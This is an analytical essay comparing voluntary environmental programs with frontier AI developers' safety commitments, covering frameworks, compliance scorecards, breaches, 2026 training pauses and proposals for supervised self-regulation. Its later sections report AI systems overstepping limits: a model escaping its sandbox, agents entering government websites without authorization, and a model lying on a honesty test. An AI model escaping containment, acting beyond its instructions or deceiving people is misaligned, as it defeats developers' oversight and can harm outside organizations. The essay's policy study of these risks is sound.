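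Each of the four explanations concerns a feature that a program may have or lack: a disaster, a threat or reward, outside checks, or data good enough to detect an effect. These features can combine in 16 ways, so ten programs cannot cover every combination, and many of the estimates are too uncertain to show which combinations worked.

Following one program through a change in its rules is a better test, because the industry and the sponsor stay the same. Responsible Care's move to outside certification is the only such change in the table with controlled studies of its effects. Agencies could create more such tests, for example by auditing randomly chosen members and comparing their emissions with those of the rest. Coglianese similarly urges agencies to design voluntary programs so that they can be evaluated.

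### Low cost, learning and benefits to non-members

Defenders of voluntary programs can argue that a comparison of members with non-members misses much of the benefit. A program may teach members cheaper ways to cut pollution, and non-members may then copy them. Suppose the program leads each member to cut *m* tons and each non-member to cut *s* tons. The comparison shows

*m* − *s* tons per member,

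while the total cut is

(number of members × *m*) + (number of non-members × *s*).

If a program leads 20 members to cut 10 tons each, and 80 non-members who learn from them to cut 6 tons each, the measured gap is 4 tons per member, or 80 tons in all. The program's total effect is 200 + 480 = 680 tons. If the non-members learned everything the members did, the gap would be zero. Lyon and Maxwell therefore argue that researchers may be unable to detect any difference between the two groups after the early phases of even a successful program.

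There is some evidence of this. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, found that evaluations can significantly underestimate what 33/50 achieved if they ignore benefits to non-members. Lange (2008), in *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers*, studied a partnership on coal ash from power plants. The partnership looked unsuccessful when he compared partners with non-partners, but successful once he allowed for its effects on non-partners.

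Researchers can also compare places that have programs with places that don't. Bui and Kapon (2012), whose work Griffiths and colleagues summarize, found that state pollution prevention programs lowered the average plant's yearly TRI releases by 10 to 15 percent compared with plants in states without such programs. This method captures benefits that spread within a state. But states that run these programs may also regulate more strictly, which would make the programs look more effective than they are.

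In California, at least two of three utility programs that gave households expert advice produced energy savings of several percent. The savings came mainly from changes such as maintaining appliances better and giving up a second refrigerator, which households had vaguely known about but tended not to make until an expert suggested them. Climate Wise offered companies free expert advice too, but researchers detected no lasting savings, so companies may have less to learn than households.

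Low cost is a better argument for some voluntary programs than for others. Eleven of the EPA's climate programs together cost it about $11 million in 2006, but all its voluntary programs cost about $352 million that year. By comparison, its budget for compliance and enforcement in 2015 was a little over $790 million. When voluntary programs cost that much, an agency has to ask what the money could have achieved if spent on enforcement.

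Coglianese and Nash consider benefits to non-members weak at best, and some side effects are harmful. Aragón-Correa and colleagues note that an industry's voluntary standards can improve the reputation of firms that never adopt them. A program may also persuade politicians that a problem is under control. If non-members then pollute more, *s* is negative and the measured gap makes the program look better than it is. A null result can therefore be read as a hidden success only with separate evidence that non-members improved because of the program.

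Morgenstern and Pizer see a role for voluntary programs where mandatory ones lack legal or political support or would take a long time to set up. They note that even a 5 percent cut in energy use could save billions of dollars. But they write in Resources that there is little case for a voluntary program when policymakers clearly want firms to change a great deal.

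## The record of frontier AI developers' voluntary commitments

Frontier AI developers have made joint promises to governments since 2023, and several have also written their own safety frameworks. As in the environmental programs, each company decides whether to take part and largely sets its own goals. No study appears to have estimated the program effect of these commitments. The evidence consists of scorecards, documented breaches and a few costly decisions.

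### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having testers try to provoke dangerous behavior in the companies' models, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

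The White House wrote these commitments but set up no way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. They pledged to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The White House had given every company the same list of commitments, but under the Seoul agreement each company set its own risk thresholds, much as Climate Leaders members chose their own goals.

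Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released theirs around the time of a summit in Paris in February 2025, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

Some companies signed the Seoul commitments and then published little. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among the original signatories. Two years later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Z.ai as having no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The commitments carry no penalty for this, so a company can take credit for signing without fulfilling them.

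### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. They then searched for evidence in what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

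| Companies | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent.

Early signatories did better, as early joiners did in the utilities' Climate Challenge, but the kind of company may matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for frontier developers, and averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the September group's average.

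The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit. This matters most for the security of model weights, since describing defenses in detail can help attackers. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three of the other five companies met two of the three security indicators, which leaves one each for the remaining two, a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

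Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats.

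None of this shows what the commitments changed. A company earns the same point whether it adopted a practice because of its pledge or would have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report on their actions after six months, partly to help distinguish these two cases.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these capabilities, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

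Anthropic previously committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. In place of the old commitment, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

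The table compares the two frameworks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve |
| Outside review | If OpenAI thinks it is warranted and it is available | About once a year on procedures; on the risks themselves, compulsory only in limited cases |
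| When development must stop | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | In two situations that depend on competitors |

Insiders make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An advisory group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits so much that the public couldn't judge it. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot block a release.

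*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits the risk reports and roadmap with improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar doubt about Google DeepMind, finding it unclear who there could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

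### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

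- It has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

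That doesn't cover the case where competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors no longer applies if even one of them lacks strong safeguards. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of adopting such safeguards, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent. With ten competitors, it would be 11 percent.

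Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument goes further than the usual free-riding problem, because it implies that acting alone might do harm. It may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making it, since the company would lose business by pausing.

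Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives a different reason. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim had been to force developers to work urgently on safeguards, because they could not train the next model until the safeguards were in place. But Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the rule also created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

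GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfill, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also already weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### Missed and reinterpreted commitments

At a 2023 summit in the United Kingdom, four developers agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. Three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

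Gallagher describes several later cases documented by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In one, from February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative, and that OpenAI had not shown it had them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

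The framework's text better supports the critics' reading. Its list of requirements for such a model includes these safeguards for large-scale use inside the company and does not make them conditional on autonomy. Autonomy appears only in the adjacent description of the risk, which gives OpenAI's reading weak support.

Google promises in its framework to run new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the watchdog that its tests of the earlier model still applied, then said it had run more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

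The clearest breach was xAI's. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its commitments by finishing one round of tests three days late and by running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the risk had been minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work.

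These cases show that developers sometimes interpret a rule in their own favor when following it would delay a product, and that nobody outside the company can settle a dispute over its meaning before release. They do not show how often this happens, because a watchdog looks for failures and does not count releases that followed the rules.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of its index, using evidence up to June 3. The numerical scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and use a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

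| Developer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | Not given |

Meta came fourth, and no company scored above C− for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The reviewers also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

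The grades are informed opinions about a company's whole approach to safety, so they don't measure whether it kept its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Four companies, including all three with failing grades, did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may reflect the missing answers as well as poor practice. The coalition that graded ski resorts had the same difficulty.

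### Pauses in 2026

Developers have also made costly decisions that no law appears to have required. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the company's concern to a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early signs that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring used about 20 percent extra computing power.

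The pause is some evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI, because the framework's rule on halting development was meant for models near the Critical threshold. But the breach would have given OpenAI a reason to pause even without the framework. OpenAI also had to judge for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it announced the rewrite when Astra was already close to that threshold. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed it. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

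OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without authorization. During the pause, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

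Delaying a product in a competitive market probably put OpenAI at some disadvantage, which counts against the view that its commitments were only for show. But the company was also under outside pressure. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the industry was facing growing demands for accountability.

Anthropic took the opposite position in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision.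 Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier, so a developer can do more than its written commitments require, as well as less.

The delay may do little to slow the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate comes from a model and covers only timing, so the delay could still be worthwhile if the extra work makes the next system safer.

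Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The industry is therefore only partly "pre-accident".

### What is now law

Some of these commitments are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and developers that sign its Code of Practice take on similar obligations.

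The early frameworks helped make these laws possible because legislators built on what companies were already doing. Wildeford argues that this is a normal path to regulation and that American aviation rules also grew out of airlines' voluntary standards. He adds that courts can treat common industry practice as a standard of reasonable care, so a voluntary commitment may increase a careless company's legal liability.

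The American laws let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher considers the legal document much thinner because it defines risk levels without tying them to binding safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI likewise released a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A developer may therefore be able to weaken its voluntary framework without breaking the law.

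SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a level Anthropic was reportedly approaching. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For the same company, the maximum would be $600 million.

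Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as in financial accounting, because an audit is of little use if a company has written itself easy rules. She also reports Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which requirements would be best. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress acted on this, publishing and following a framework could become voluntary again in the United States.

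## How far the environmental results carry over to frontier AI

Few writers on AI governance have drawn on the evidence about environmental programs. Wang and colleagues warn that voluntary measures often lack any monitoring, citing a review by Aragón-Correa and colleagues. Von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, ends a case study of the chemical industry's program with lessons for AI standards. He finds that weak sanctions and companies' freedom to choose their own auditors limited the program's credibility, but that a program can start weak and become stricter. Neither work uses the studies comparing members with non-members to predict how much frontier AI safety frameworks will change what developers do.

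### The pessimistic argument

A pessimistic prediction needs four premises:

1. Developers write their own targets.
2. Publishing a framework earns a developer reputation or political protection, whatever it does afterwards.
3. A developer that breaks its framework faces little punishment.
4. Voluntary programs with these features change members' conduct little.

If all four are true, the frameworks will probably change little beyond what developers would have done anyway.

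Developers mostly write their own targets and can rewrite them. A 33/50 member chose its own goal, but the EPA fixed the baseline year and the list of chemicals, so a company that fell behind could not change how its progress was measured. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework when a model was already close to the highest threshold. Still, self-written targets aren't always easy. OpenAI's models have crossed thresholds that OpenAI set, so the company did not set those thresholds too high for its models to reach.

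The evidence for a reputational reward is weaker. Most skiers didn't know about their resort's environmental awards, and von Knebel suspects that public opinion matters less to AI developers than it did to chemical companies. A framework can also damage a developer's reputation. Critics couldn't have accused xAI of exceeding its own limit on lying if xAI hadn't published the limit. Political protection may be worth more, since a government that has just obtained promises has less reason to legislate. Wildeford argues that the promises also create an implicit threat, because backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action, though only if people are paying attention.

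AI companies have so far faced little punishment for dropping voluntary commitments. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, and Wildeford cites this as an example of how companies can withdraw from such promises with minimal immediate repercussions. The newer state and European laws provide for fines, but a developer can often weaken the voluntary part of its framework without breaking those laws.

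The claim that such programs change little has the least support of the four. Findings on 33/50, where companies set their own goals and faced no sanctions, still conflict. Few null results besides those for Climate Wise and Climate Challenge are precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely. The environmental evidence therefore supports predicting that the frameworks will have a small average effect, with a real chance of a moderate one, rather than no effect.

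That prediction also assumes that AI developers resemble the companies in these programs, and in several ways they don't.

### A dozen developers and no public register

The main studies of 33/50 and Responsible Care covered hundreds or thousands of firms, while perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier models. Free-riding should be less of a problem in a very small group. In the earlier example, a clean-up cost a firm $5 million and was worth $2 million to each of ten firms, or $20 million in all. If only three firms shared that $20 million, each would receive about $6.7 million and would pay for its own clean-up whatever the others did. If twelve firms shared it, each would receive about $1.7 million, which is less than the clean-up cost. The small number of developers therefore helps only if two or three of them have most of the industry's reputation at stake.

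A small group is also easier to watch. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) points out that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of stockbrokers, and that hiding would be harder among a handful of AI developers. But he adds that each developer has far more political influence than a typical broker. Von Knebel suggests concentrating on the few most influential developers rather than seeking wide membership, and hopes an especially responsible one could pass its habits on to the others. Large chemical companies did teach smaller ones how to control emissions, but AI developers may be less willing to share what they know if it also helps a rival build better models.

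AI has no counterpart to the TRI, which is a reason for pessimism about its safety frameworks. Plants reported the same chemicals in the same units, so regulators, investors and neighbors could compare them. AI developers choose many of their own tests and describe the results in their own terms. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found this problem in the first round of a reporting scheme backed by the G7 countries. The scheme's flexibility let many kinds of organization take part but made their reports hard to compare. Some of the better evidence that firms respond to outside pressure, such as the 7 percent cut in emission rates at power plants that had to report, comes from compulsory disclosure, and AI developers do not yet face equivalent pressure.

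That could change. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. A list of incidents would still differ from the TRI, because a plant releases chemicals every year, but a developer might go years without a serious incident and then have a catastrophic one.

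### Rare disasters and steady emissions

Rarity makes it hard to learn whether the frameworks work. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1 percent chance of a severe accident every year, and effective frameworks would halve it. The chance of ten years without any accident is

0.99<sup>120</sup> = 30 percent without effective frameworks, and

0.995<sup>120</sup> = 55 percent with them.

A decade without an accident would be weak evidence that the frameworks worked, because effective frameworks would less than double the chance of such a decade compared with ineffective ones. Even with data on nearly 3,000 chemical plants, economists found only weak evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

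Companies also tend to prepare badly for disasters they have never experienced. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on why people buy too little insurance against unlikely catastrophes. They may treat a very small probability as zero, or believe they are less at risk than others. Managers show these biases too, although older firms in industries that have had catastrophes handle such risks better. Frontier AI developers are mostly young, and their industry has not yet had a catastrophe.

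Even a company that judges the odds correctly may spend too little on preventing accidents, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do $5 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $2 billion a year is worth it for society. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. If it considers only its own losses, it will not buy the precaution.

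Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents cost the company more than pollution did. AI risks also differ in how much they hurt the developer. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another firm's systems, the developer may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. If thieves steal its model weights, the developer loses its most valuable property. But if a customer uses a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers. By this reasoning, the frameworks are likely to do more to prevent escapes and thefts than misuse.

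The environmental results give little reason to expect that voluntary frameworks would prevent the worst cases. An AI catastrophe might begin as an accident inside a company, but the company would bear only a small part of the damage, as with pollution. Elliott's weak results on everyday safety at chemical plants also suggest that preventing small escapes may not prevent a large one.

### A race among developers who fear the outcome

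A chemical company that bought cleaner equipment gave up some profit but rarely risked its place in the industry. Thomas argues that a frontier developer that releases a model late loses customers, and may then lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses an economic model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company whose survival depends mainly on avoiding accidents may take even more care than one that could pay for all the damage. A company that is more likely to fail for lack of profit takes less care. Developers that depend on new investment to keep competing may well be in this last position, which would make them less likely to follow their frameworks when doing so becomes expensive.

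On the other hand, several developers say they fear the harm themselves. The leaders of a polluting company could live far from its plants, but moving away would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe. Staff who share the fear can also pressure their employers, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Internal support mattered in the environmental programs too, where it distinguished members of the EPA's Performance Track from other companies.

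But fear can also lead developers to race. A developer that thinks its rivals are careless may decide it is safest to stay ahead of them, and Anthropic has used a version of this argument to justify weakening its promise to pause. Thomas interprets safety researchers' resignations as a sign that competitive pressure is stronger than the companies' safeguards. Still, developers have delayed important work for days or weeks in 2026. Those delays are some evidence that companies can slow down during a race, but they were short, and the developers were also under other pressures.

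### Law in force and the threat of more

Environmental programs often gave firms a way to avoid regulation, but some frontier AI commitments have already become law. The frameworks should therefore be somewhat more effective than a voluntary pledge alone, at least where the law requires developers to follow them.

Developers also face a credible regulatory threat. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A threat like this gives developers a reason to keep the government's trust but leaves them unsure exactly what to do. The metal finishers knew which chemicals the EPA's proposed rule would cover and could concentrate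 on those. A developer facing case-by-case intervention may benefit more from lobbying than from an extra month of testing.

Voluntary programs can also influence later laws. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Responsible Care added a security code under which companies assessed how vulnerable their plants were to attack. Von Knebel reports that the federal government later included these assessments in its own anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants. Early AI frameworks have already contributed to legislation in the same way. Before such laws exist, however, voluntary programs may create a false sense of security, which von Knebel considers a danger if early AI standards are weak.

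### Aviation and nuclear power

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make an optimistic case from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both, and that similar bodies could reduce AI risks without burdening firms excessively. They stress that human safety is paramount in both industries and that firms worked through joint bodies, which could draw on their members' expertise and resources. For AI, they look to the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium convened by the US AI Safety Institute. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators rather than leaving everything to the companies.

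Besides a joint body, nuclear power had pressure among operators, a mutual insurer and federal regulators who acted as a check. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits these with making it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. AI developers have some reason to press each other, because a serious accident at one company would damage them all. But they have no equivalent insurer, and no federal agency licenses their models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Insurance alone would not make up for what is missing. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides further cover above that.

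These industries also learned from disasters. US nuclear operators founded their safety body after the accident at Three Mile Island, which neither regulation nor insurance had prevented. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an airline flight at less than 1 in 98 million, a level reached after a century of "hard lessons". It proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, through which the industry and government study safety data together. Both precedents show what an industry can achieve once it has learned from accidents what to prevent. The environmental programs that started without a crisis are more relevant to what an industry will do before then.

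Airlines and reactor operators also bear much of the loss from their own accidents, because a crash destroys an aircraft and frightens passengers, and a meltdown ruins the plant. The success of their safety bodies is therefore consistent with the better results for accidents under Responsible Care. It suggests that an AI industry body might do well at preventing escapes and thefts, but it is much weaker evidence about harm that falls on outsiders.

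Another problem is that two industries with good safety records can show how an effective industry body works, but not how often industry bodies are effective. Simpson and colleagues rely on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. This evidence can show a lot about how safety improved, but it cannot easily separate the industry body's contribution from that of regulation and better technology. The environmental studies are less encouraging partly because they include programs that disappointed, and partly because many try to estimate what would have happened without the program.

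*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that recent work on domestic AI safety is "quite optimistic" about adapting methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. But many of those methods, such as liability rules and insurance requirements, are compulsory, so optimism about them should not extend to frameworks that developers write for themselves.

### Self-regulation under government supervision

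Thomas's proposal keeps the industry body but puts it under a government agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Firms must belong to it to trade securities, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In the AI version:

- Every US company with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations would have to join.
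- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three.
- The body's staff would test models, including those used only inside a company, and audit how developers train and monitor them.
- The supervising agency would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.
- Penalties would range from extra tests to fines and the suspension of a model.

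This would remove most of what the pessimistic argument depends on. A developer could not stay out, set its own target or judge whether it had met that target. Thomas also includes a threat of regulation, because he expects that without pressure the body would write only the minimum the law required.

Responsible Care shows how such a body could still fail. The program's outside auditors checked management systems, and no rule required a particular cut in pollution. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified collective action problems in the program and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry. An AI body would repeat the mistake if its staff confirmed that a developer had a process for managing risk but did not test whether the model was dangerous. Thomas's plan for direct testing addresses this if the tests are good enough.

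Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an industry-funded organization under federal oversight and cites as precedents FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Google's support is ambiguous evidence for such a regulator, because the company may want rules that bind its rivals as well as itself, or it may expect a regulator with industry members on its board to be lenient. Ecolabels with industry sponsors had the weakest rules.

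Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Cato Institute argues that the Constitution bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power unless the government controls it, and that more control brings more of the procedures and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages as a self-regulatory body, but doubts that it would, because it does not usually let civil servants earn the $1 million a year that he thinks good AI engineers cost.

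Thomas suggests a voluntary version until Congress acts, in which developers that follow the rules get access to federal contracts. In the environmental programs, incentives affected how many firms joined more than how much each firm did. Contracts might therefore persuade developers to join without changing their conduct much, unless the government also checked that they followed the rules.

### Predictions that could fail

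The environmental results and the differences between the industries lead to six predictions.

| Prediction | Data that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt commitments late comply less | Compliance by date of adoption, among companies of similar size and business | Late adopters comply as well as similar early ones |
| Developers publish favorable results and leave out others | A full list of tests and incidents, to compare with what each company published | The published results are typical of the full list |
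| Developers comply better where outsiders verify the result | Compliance with the same commitment before and after outside testing begins, with untested developers for comparison | Compliance improves no more than at untested developers |
| Developers do more about harm that they would pay for themselves | Missed or delayed safeguards against escapes and theft, compared with those against misuse | Developers neglect both equally, or neglect misuse less |
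| Developers test less when a rival is close | Days and staff hours of testing before each release, with the dates of rivals' releases | Testing does not shrink under competition |
| Adopting a framework changes conduct little on average | Testing and release practices before and after adoption, at adopters and at companies that had not yet adopted | Adopters change a great deal and the others do not |

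The White House scores fit the prediction about late adopters, but early and late signatories may have scored differently because they are different kinds of companies. The Seoul commitments are a better test, because companies that signed on the same day published their frameworks at different times, and some published very little.

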